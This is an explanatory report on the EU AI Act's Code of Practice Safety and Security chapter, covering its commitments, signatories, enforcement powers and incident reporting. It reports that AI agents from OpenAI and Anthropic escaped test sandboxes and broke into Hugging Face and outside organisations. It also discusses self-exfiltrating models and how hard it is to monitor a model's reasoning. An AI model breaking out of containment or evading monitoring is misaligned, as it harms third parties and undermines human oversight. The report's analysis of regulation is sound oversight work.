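# The EU Code of Practice's Safety and Security chapter since 2025: supervision, compliance and revision

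## What the chapter requires and how the first year worked

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of rules that companies developing large AI models and offering them in the European Union can use to show that they comply with the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the code on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for every provider of a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks and that other firms can build into their products. The third chapter, Safety and Security, concerns only the most capable of these models. Under the Act, a provider is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market, wherever it is headquartered.

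Thirteen independent experts led the drafting for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of GPAI models. The Commission counts over 1,400 participants and more than 1,600 written submissions. The resulting chapter for the most advanced models, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), contains ten numbered Commitments, each with Measures that put it into practice.

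### The models and the legal duty

The AI Act classifies a model as a "GPAI model with systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this is hard to judge directly, Article 51 presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The threshold was still 10^25 after the EU amended the Act in July 2026, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

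In a statement that accompanies the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs wrote that they had assumed the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 providers. They gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models it would cover. They warned that a fixed compute threshold might take in hundreds of models within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold or give providers a quick way to contest it.

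Article 55 places four duties on the provider of such a model:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may come from developing, releasing or using it;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay";
- keep the model and its physical infrastructure under adequate cybersecurity protection.

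These duties are binding but very general. Article 55 does not specify how many days "undue delay" allows or when protection is "adequate". Article 56 therefore requires the AI Office to encourage codes of practice that fill in the detail, and Article 55(2) lets providers rely on such a code to demonstrate compliance until a European harmonised standard exists. If no adequate code had been ready by 2 August 2025, the Commission could have imposed its own common rules.

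### The ten Commitments

A company that signs the Code is a signatory. In outline, signatories undertake the following:

1. They adopt a state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework, the document that sets out how they assess and limit systemic risk across their models, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy.
2. They identify the systemic risks of each model and write scenarios of how each risk could materialise.
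3. They analyse those risks through model evaluations, risk modelling, estimates of likelihood and severity, and monitoring after release.
4. They define in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and proceed with development, release or use only if the model stays within it.
5. They apply safety mitigations that keep the risk acceptable throughout the model's life.
6. They secure the model and its infrastructure against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release.
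7. They give the AI Office a Model Report, which covers one model's risks and mitigations, by the time the model reaches the market, and then keep it up to date.
8. They assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the company, with the staff, money and computing power to match.
9. They report serious incidents within fixed periods after learning of their model's involvement: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm.
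10. They document how they have carried out the chapter, and publish summaries of their Framework and Model Reports where assessing or mitigating systemic risk makes that necessary.

Commitment 2 leaves signatories some room to decide which risks a model poses, but every signatory must assess four. The first is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents. The second is loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The third is cyber offence, which covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for instance on critical infrastructure. The fourth is harmful manipulation, which means strategically distorting what large populations or high-stakes decision-makers believe or do.

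Commitment 5 has a single Measure, which requires safety mitigations to be "appropriate". This includes being robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) or fine-tuning that strips out its safeguards. Mitigations must also suit the way the company releases the model, since a filter on the company's own servers does nothing once anyone can download the model. The Measure gives eight examples, including filtering the training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests, and opening access in stages, first to vetted users. None is compulsory, but the remaining risk must fall within the limits the company set itself under Commitment 4, so a great deal depends on how strict those limits are. As a check on this, the company must use its Model Report to justify in detail why the risk is acceptable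 and to describe every mitigation and its limitations.

Commitment 6 is more prescriptive. A signatory must first define a Security Goal, which names the attackers its defences should stop. These must include at least insiders and "non-state external threats". The chapter's glossary, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, describes the latter as a group roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals, working for several months with a budget of up to EUR 1 million and major attack infrastructure but no prior access to the target. Insiders can be employees or AI models that try to copy themselves out of the developer's systems. The minimum does not name state intelligence services, so they are covered only if the signatory counts them among its "other expected threat actors", as a leading developer arguably should.

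An appendix lists specific protections, including multi-factor authentication, a register of every device that stores the model's parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model), encryption of those parameters in storage and transit, background checks, and regular red-teaming (mock attacks by hired testers). A signatory may replace a listed protection with another that achieves the same objective, and may phase the protections in as the model's capabilities grow. Commitment 6 does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little. This exemption covers more models as stronger ones become available to download.

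### What a signature does

Signing the Code creates no new legal obligations. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes a signature as a signal of intent to adhere, and a signatory may withdraw it at any time. The Commission and the AI Board, an advisory body of the member states, endorsed the Code as adequate on 1 August 2025, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025). A signatory can therefore point to the Code as its means of complying with the Act, and it benefits because the Commission's supervision concentrates on whether it adheres to the Code.

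This falls short of what EU law calls a presumption of conformity, under which a company counts as compliant until an authority shows otherwise. Article 55(2) reserves that presumption for providers that follow a European harmonised standard, and only to the extent that the standard covers the duty in question. A provider that follows the Code has an accepted method of showing that it complies, but it must still show it. Samwald and colleagues state in the chapter's objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". A provider that follows the Code can also still be fined, though Latham & Watkins note that the AI Office will take its commitments under the Code into account when setting the amount.

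Companies that don't sign the Code must still comply with the AI Act. Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign (UGGC Avocats, 2025). If it places a model with systemic risk on the EU market, it must demonstrate compliance by "alternative adequate means", report the measures it has taken, and explain how they satisfy the Act. The European Commission (2025), in its questions and answers on signing, suggests a gap analysis that compares the company's measures with those in the Code. It adds that non-signatories may face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about what they do.

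That makes the Code something of a yardstick even for companies that rejected it. Latham & Watkins think the AI Office may, for practical reasons, look for comparable standards from non-signatories, but point out that holding them to the Code's requirements would undermine its voluntary character.

### Who has signed

The Code had 26 signatories when the Commission announced the first ones on 1 August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By early February 2026 a compliance newsletter, *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), put the number at 29 and noted that Meta and Chinese developers had still not signed. On 9 September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* named only 21. Seven are large developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The other 14 are AI Studio Delta,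 Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. Elon Musk's xAI is listed separately as a signatory of only the Safety and Security chapter.

The Commission's list does not include a reason for the fall. The fall does not seem to have affected the companies that matter most for this chapter, since all seven large developers were signatories in February and still were in September.

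The 22 signatories are not necessarily all carrying out the ten Commitments, because Article 56(7) lets a provider without a systemic-risk model limit its adherence to the duties that apply to all GPAI providers, unless it expressly asks to join the full Code. The chapter clearly applies to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose models the chairs gave as examples. It very probably applies to xAI too, since a company with no systemic-risk model, and no plans for one, would have little reason to choose this chapter. Of the rest, Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral AI are the most likely to be covered, because they are large developers that could have models above the compute threshold. The chapter will probably stay irrelevant to most of the others unless they train far larger models.

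xAI's partial signature has a simple legal effect. On systemic risk the company can rely on the Code like any other signatory. On transparency and copyright it is in the same position as Meta and has to prove compliance by other means.

### The grace period

The Act's duties for GPAI providers began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Article 113 set the earlier date for the duties but excluded Article 101, which allows the Commission to fine GPAI providers. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among the other steps that became possible only on 2 August 2026. Under Article 111(3), providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

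A provider that released a systemic-risk model on 20 July 2025, 13 days before the duties began, has until 2 August 2027 to make it comply. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) gives 2027 as the year in which the rules become enforceable for existing models. The chapter allows a lighter assessment for a model that is no riskier than a "safe reference model". A model released before the chapter's publication on 10 July 2025 can serve as that reference without a full assessment, provided that the signatory knows enough about it and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. A model released on 20 July has to go through the full process before it can serve as one.

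A model released on 15 October 2025 had no such extra time, and the duties applied from its first day on the market. If its provider was a signatory following the chapter to the letter, it had to confirm its Framework by 1 October, two weeks before release. The Model Report was due on 15 October. If the AI Office considered the company to be acting in good faith, it could accept an interim version that day and the full report up to 15 business days later, in early November. An updated report would normally have followed by mid-April 2026 if the model was still among the company's most capable. Until 2 August 2026, the AI Office could ask for cooperation but could not impose a fine. Any failing that continued past that date became open to enforcement. Article 113 does not settle whether the Commission can fine a provider for a breach that began and ended before then.

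The provider of a model released on 15 September 2026 must produce the same assessments and documents, and from the day of release the AI Office can demand information and the Commission can impose fines.

The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act and moved several other dates, but left these unchanged. The EU published it in its official journal on 24 July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the AI Office's powers began. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it postpones the obligations for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that covers uses such as recruitment and credit, to December 2027 and August 2028. The GPAI dates of 2 August 2025, 2026 and 2027 all remain in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended text.

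The AI Office also promised signatories leniency for the first year, though the European Commission worded the promise in two ways. In its general questions and answers, last updated on 20 July 2026, the Commission wrote that if signatories did not implement every commitment immediately, the AI Office would not consider them to have broken the Code and would "not reproach them for violating the AI Act". The AI Office would instead treat them as acting in good faith and work with them towards full compliance. In its questions and answers on signing, the Commission wrote more cautiously that the AI Office would "not necessarily" consider such companies to have broken their commitments, and gave the cybersecurity measures under Commitment 6 as an example of work that takes time.

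A company would be unwise to treat either version as immunity. Both appear on explanatory web pages rather than in law, and the more generous one has an end date, after which the Commission "will enforce full compliance". The AI Office could not punish anyone during that year, so the promise did not save signatories from any fines at the time. It probably helped by letting a company tell the AI Office about unfinished work without the admission counting against it later.

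### The Signatory Taskforce

Halfway through the grace period, the signatories got their own forum, the Signatory Taskforce. It first met on 30 January 2026, and its members included OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice* (2026). The AI Office announced the taskforce on 2 February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2026).

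*EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (Werner, 2026) describes how the taskforce works. Membership is optional for signatories, though most have joined. The AI Office chairs the taskforce and must convene it at least once a year, and it can call more meetings on its own initiative or at the members' request. Members exchange views on how to apply the Commitments, discuss new research and technical developments, and may comment on draft guidance. They can also gather views from outsiders. The taskforce is modelled on the one under the EU's code on disinformation, where companies also make voluntary commitments alongside a binding law.

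The Taskforce only advises, and its comments on guidance do not replace the AI Office's public consultations. Civil society groups and companies that have not signed the code cannot be members. Outsiders can follow the work through a published rulebook, the Vademecum, which includes the list of members, and through meeting summaries, but the summaries are high-level and omit commercially confidential information. This limits what outsiders can learn about how the AI Office interprets vague terms such as "appropriate", because companies may settle those interpretations with the Office in these meetings.

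The group has met far more often than required. Its fourth meeting was on 17 July 2026, about two weeks before the enforcement powers began. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the meeting covered the Safety and Security chapter as well as copyright.

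## How the AI Office enforces the rules

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to compel GPAI providers, after a year in which it could only make requests. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists three powers of increasing force: the Commission can demand information (Article 91 of the AI Act), evaluate a model (Article 92) and require the provider to act (Article 93). It can back all three with fines under Article 101. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the detailed procedure.

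### The powers, step by step

| Step | Trigger | What the provider must do | What follows refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue (Articles 91 to 93) | The AI Office chooses to hold one before a formal request | Nothing, since the Act sets no penalty for declining | The AI Office can go straight to a formal request |
| Simple request for information (Article 91) | The Commission needs documents or answers to assess compliance, or the scientific panel gives good reasons for asking | Answer correctly and completely by the deadline | A further, binding request; a misleading answer can already bring a fine |
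| Binding request (Article 91) | The simple request goes unanswered | The same | A fine |
| Model evaluation (Article 92) | The information is insufficient to judge compliance, or the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk | Give access to the model by the deadline | A fine |
| Required mitigation (Article 93) | An evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level | Put the mitigation in place | A fine |
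| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | The Commission finds it "necessary and appropriate" | Limit the model's availability or take it off the market | A fine |
| Fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach of the Act, or refusal at one of the formal steps above | Pay, or challenge the fine in court | The Commission has five years to enforce a final decision |

The split between simple and binding requests comes from the Commission's practice. The European Commission's *Article 91* provides for only one kind of request. The Commission titled its first ones "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers in the EU. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send another request, and the company then risks a fine if it still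 doesn't answer, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains. EU competition law works in a similar way. But Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with any Article 91 request, so the Commission could fine a company for ignoring even a simple one.

Article 92 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a model through an API (the interface through which other software uses the model) or by further technical means, including source code. The implementing regulation specifies that the Commission may ask for the model's parameters, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission's access can match that of the provider's own employees. The Commission may also set minimum speeds, so that a provider can't offer a connection too slow for serious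 testing, and may require the provider to switch off logs that would show what the evaluators did.

The AI Office must consult the AI Board before an evaluation, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry it out. The Commission must consider any contracts the experts had with the provider or a competitor over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert but cannot veto one.

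Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU, but it does not mention Article 55, which contains the systemic-risk duties. The Commission can require a company to mitigate a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious concern, yet the text sets no such condition for a recall. Read literally, the Commission could order a company to withdraw a model without evaluating it, but would need an evaluation before ordering the company to improve a filter. A recall without an evaluation would probably be hard to defend as proportionate, so in most cases the AI Office will need to test a model before it can demand a particular fix.

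A provider can avoid such an order by offering commitments during the structured dialogue. The Commission may then make them binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. If the provider breaks them, the Commission can reopen the case.

In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, such as keeping a model off the market. To do this, it needs only a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act.

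### How large a fine can be

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the ceiling for fines at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher for providers with a turnover above EUR 500 million. A provider with a turnover of EUR 20 billion could be fined up to EUR 600 million. For a start-up with a turnover of EUR 40 million, 3% would be only EUR 1.2 million, so its ceiling is EUR 15 million, more than a third of its turnover. Article 101 contains no lower ceiling for small companies, although every fine must be proportionate to the nature, gravity and duration of the breach.

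Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond. The response can be no longer than 50 pages, plus evidence. The Commission normally has five years from the end of the breach to impose a fine. Each investigative step, including a request for information, restarts that period, up to a maximum of ten years. This maximum excludes time when a case is before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

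The Commission must take a provider's commitments under the Code into account when setting a fine, but Article 101 does not specify whether they should raise or lower it. A signatory that followed the chapter in good faith and still fell short can expect a smaller fine. A signatory that ignored a Measure will struggle to argue that the breach was neither intentional nor negligent, because it had signed a document describing what to do. The Commission can fine a company only for infringing the Act or refusing one of the formal requests, not for breaking the Code as such.

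### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the requests went to some developers of the "most advanced" models. The Commission asked how these companies protect their models and physical infrastructure, above all how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give external evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after release.

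These questions closely follow the chapter, especially Commitment 3 on risk analysis and Commitment 6 on security. Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said some providers had not received a request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, so a request alone is not a sign of suspicion.

A much larger set of requests concerned copyright. The Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, choosing those that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the recipients of the August requests were in the US, Europe and Asia. Much of the coverage cites the figure of more than 30, but that figure does not show how many companies had to answer questions about safety.

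### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic before its powers began, Foo reported on 31 July in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. During tests, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's had gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites Euronews, the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the Commission's demand for information on 9 October.

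A second round on the incidents probably followed in November. On 24 November Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarised a report by the journalist Maximilian Henning that the Commission had requested "additional information" from both companies. It wanted to know:

- how many incidents there had been;
- where they had affected the EU;
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response;
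- what they knew about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

Henning was probably describing a new request, because the newsletter appears every two weeks and mostly covers recent news. But the passage may instead describe the October request in more detail, in which case the information was "additional" only to the companies' earlier answers.

Developers often rely on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, to catch dangerous behaviour. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this offers little practical protection, because spotting a problem in one run is very different from raising the alarm across millions of runs. If newer models' reasoning is also harder to read, a mitigation that justified releasing last year's model may not justify releasing the next one. A signatory would then have to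 revise its Model Report and perhaps add other safeguards.

By 6 December the questions had not led to a publicly known penalty. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission was assessing the companies' replies, and Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open probes into both as early as that month. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had already described the EU as investigating the companies in October. Both descriptions can be accurate because the Commission can use its investigative powers before it formally opens proceedings. Opening proceedings would mean it was considering a fine.

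### Models still in testing

Any such case will raise a dispute about whether the Act covers a model that the developer is still testing. The Commission told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data, often happens many months before release.

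Critics point to Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exemption does not cover real-world testing, but MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes a supposedly contained test and affects real systems. Küsters concludes that the Hugging Face break-in probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that Article 55 applies once a model is on the market, and that OpenAI says the model chiefly responsible for the break-in was an internal research model it had never released.

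Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as "placing on the market". He sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models.

Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, take a middle position. They conclude that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that future incidents may not be reportable. The text of the Act can produce a split result like this in four steps, whether or not they take the same route:

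1. The reporting duty in Article 55 falls on the provider of a model with systemic risk, and a company becomes a model's provider by placing it on the EU market.
2. Article 2(8) exempts testing before that point. A developer can therefore argue that an incident involving only unreleased models creates no duty to report.
3. The exception for real-world testing may not close the gap. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, and a model that breaks out of a sandbox (an isolated test environment) is not taking part in one.
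4. If a model that is already on the market contributed to the incident, the exemption for pre-market testing no longer helps the developer, who must report the incident if the harm is serious enough.

On this reading, the duty to report depends on which models were involved, which is arbitrary because the damage to the victim is the same either way. It also leaves some doubt about whether the duty applied in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI's technical report gave an internal-only research model the "broadest confirmed role", so other models may also have played a part, but MLex describes the models that left the sandbox as unreleased.

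The Commission's best argument that some duties apply before release is that Article 55 itself covers risks from a model's development as well as its release and use. The duty to notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model can also arise well before release. Both provisions would lose much of their purpose if all duties began at release.

*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover even models that a company never releases. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives this view some support because it exempts models used for purely internal processes only if they are not essential for providing a product or service to others and people's rights are not affected. A developer that uses an unreleased model to build its commercial ones may fail that test.

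The Commission seems to have the stronger argument when a model is on its way to market. Its argument is weaker for a research model that the company never intends to sell, because a recital can't override an exemption in the law's main text.

The AI Office can still do a lot without winning this argument. OpenAI and Anthropic also provide other models, and the Office can request any information it needs to judge whether those comply. That arguably includes how the companies contain their tests, since the same staff and infrastructure may handle released and unreleased models. But a recall order would have no effect on a model that isn't on the market, and a fine for failing to report an incident would depend on the disputed point.

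### Staff, experts and complaints

About 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. If the chapter applies to the 5 to 15 providers its chairs expected, the office has roughly three to eight safety officials per company, and the largest companies have thousands of employees. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also supports the Commission, and Anthropic has offered it access to its Mythos model.

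The Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts on 1 June, according to its announcement *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model, which can lead to an evaluation, and can ask the Commission to request information from a provider. The Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* states that members serve renewable 24-month terms and that the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of their models. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, Mätzler reports.

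*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Yicai article, describes three reporting channels that opened in August: a complaint tool for the public, another for companies that build products on someone else's model, and a confidential whistleblower tool for people who work with AI providers. The whistleblower tool may prove the most useful for enforcing the chapter, because insiders can know about a security failure that would never appear in a Model Report.

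The AI Office needs sources of information other than the companies. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. He told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs, but that the Commission must give it political backing, resources and technical expertise. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, thinks requests for information are a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act.

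The civil society organisations The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain made a more detailed case in an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarised in November. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. They want the Commission to follow its requests with the rest of its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to verify providers' reports of their computing power and test results, since the most demanding duties depend on these declarations.

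When reporters asked in September about a proposal to slow AI development, a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. That is fair about the legal powers, apart from the dispute over testing, but it doesn't address whether 40 people are enough to use them. The AI Office can't easily verify a company's answers without evaluating the model, and by early December it had not publicly announced an evaluation.

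## What is known about signatories' compliance

Outsiders can check signatories' commitments far more easily than their compliance. The AI Office receives the full Frameworks and Model Reports, but the public gets summaries at most, and only where Measure 10.2 requires publication. A signatory can leave out sensitive commercial information and any detail whose publication would weaken its safeguards. It doesn't have to publish anything from the Model Report for a model no riskier than a safe reference model.

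A summary of a signatory's Framework can reveal that a promise is weaker than the chapter requires, although the full version may fill the gap. It can't show whether staff kept the promise. At least once a year, each signatory must assess how well it has followed its Framework and record any lapses and the reasons for them, but the chapter doesn't require it to publish this assessment. Outsiders have therefore learned most about signatories' conduct from incidents, several of which came to light through a victim, independent researchers or a journalist.

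### What the companies have published

OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) appeared on 31 July, two days before the AI Office's powers began. The company cites its pre-release testing, its system cards (public reports on a model's abilities, risks and test results), its network of outside red-teamers and its work with government testing institutes in the US and UK. The paper includes no test results and doesn't go through the Commitments one by one, so it describes OpenAI's programmes without providing evidence of compliance.

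OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, announced in May 2026, is more informative. It is the public summary of the company's Framework under the Code, and also its framework under California's law on frontier AI. Anthropic published a similar document, the *Frontier Compliance Framework*, in December 2025 with the Californian law in mind. On its Transparency Hub, last updated in July 2026, Anthropic describes it as the compliance framework for that law "and other regulatory requirements". Anthropic's framework covers all four risks that the chapter requires signatories to assess.

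| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Safety mitigations | Holds back a model if its remaining risk is too high, until further mitigations reduce it; monitors use after release with classifiers (automated filters) and human review | Matches mitigations to tiers of model capability; uses classifiers to detect misuse; vets cybersecurity professionals who want fewer restrictions on certain models |
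| Security mitigations | Encrypts model parameters, requires several people to approve access, and runs models in sandboxes with outgoing connections restricted by default | Requires two parties to authorise access, checks each user's permissions and uses multi-factor authentication |
| External evaluation | "May" seek input from independent evaluators | Has worked with the UK and US government institutes and with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models |
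| Evidence it cites | System cards, security audits and certification | System cards, outside security assessments, and Risk Reports every three to six months that external parties can review |

The clearest shortfall in OpenAI's published framework concerns harmful manipulation. The chapter requires measurable risk tiers for each of the four mandatory risks, and an estimate of the likelihood and severity of the harm. OpenAI has tiers for the other three, but calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and does not yet estimate that risk. It argues that monitoring after release works better here than testing beforehand. Measure 4.1 allows a signatory to use something other than tiers only for risks outside the mandatory four, though OpenAI may be right about the science. Unless OpenAI's unredacted Framework goes further, the company has not fully carried out Commitment 4. The AI Office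 was lenient about unfinished work of this kind only until August 2026.

OpenAI's wording on external evaluation is also weaker than the chapter's. The chapter requires signatories to ensure that qualified independent evaluators test a model, unless it is no riskier than a safe reference model or an early search for evaluators has failed. OpenAI's wording uses "may", which leaves the choice to the company. Its practice could well be better than its wording, given its work with the government institutes. For both companies, a list of partners doesn't show whether evaluators got what the chapter requires, such as enough time (it suggests at least 20 business days for most tests) and, where appropriate, access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Anthropic does say that, where eligible, outside testers can use settings under which it retains none of their data, which fits the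 chapter's ban on storing or analysing evaluators' test runs without permission.

OpenAI's list of security protections closely follows the chapter's appendix, but the company's public summary does not name the attackers these protections should stop. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI is preparing only for criminal groups or also for state intelligence services. The AI Office should know, because the Model Report is supposed to include the Security Goal, which specifies those attackers.

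OpenAI applies its framework to models it has released and, "in some cases", to models it uses internally, where the risk is that a model circumvents oversight. The chapter covers a model's whole life, including development. The Commission has also interpreted the duty to mitigate broadly. In April 2026 its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Code required Anthropic to deal with risks from services that "may or may not be offered in Europe" (Landauro, 2026, *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*).

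Less evidence is available on the other large signatories. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) lists version 3.0 of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, and xAI's Risk Management Framework, from August 2025. Both appeared within three months of the Code and long before enforcement, so they can show only what the companies intended at that stage. Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral AI are on the European Commission's list of signatories to the full Code, but the institute's comparison does not include them. If they have models with systemic risk, the AI Office should have their Frameworks. Outsiders cannot tell from the signatures alone what mitigations these companies use.

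### Independent assessments

No public assessment appears to have scored signatories on how well they follow the final chapter. The research that comes closest compares documents.

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares leading companies' voluntary commitments and practices with the safety and security measures proposed in the Code's third draft. It appeared on 11 July 2025, a day after the final Code. The comparison helps show how far the drafters were building on what companies already did, but it can't show whether those companies later changed anything because of the Code.

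The Future of Life Institute used the Code's final text to assess companies in November 2025. Its *Indicator Risk Treatment* compares company frameworks with Commitments 5 and 6. *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares them with the Code's commitments on deciding whether to proceed with a model and allocating responsibility. *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) measures incident reporting against Commitment 9. The first two rely on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025. Both companies have since published the compliance documents described above, so these comparisons are out of date for the two signatories with the most public evidence.

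A proper test of the chapter would require Model Reports, evaluation records and security systems, which the AI Office can demand access to but outside researchers can't.

### When a signatory must report an incident

Commitment 9 turns the Act's general duty to report serious incidents into a procedure:

1. The signatory looks for incidents. Besides monitoring its own models, it reviews police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and tells users and other companies how they can report problems.
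2. It judges whether its model led to serious harm, directly or indirectly. It doesn't need proof, since a reasonable suspicion is enough.
3. It sends the AI Office an initial report. The deadline of two to 15 days, depending on the harm, runs from the day it learned of its model's involvement, not from the day of the incident. The five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches covers cyberattacks and the theft or escape of a model's parameters. The 15-day limit covers serious harm to health, property or the environment and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.
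4. The initial report gives the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its role, the company's response, and any action it recommends to the authorities. If the company doesn't yet know something, it notes that in the report.
5. It updates the report at least every four weeks until it has taken corrective measures.
6. It sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. This adds an analysis of the root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed, and related patterns such as data on near misses.

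Signatories do not have to file a separate report on a near miss, in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. They must still take it into account when they assess risks.

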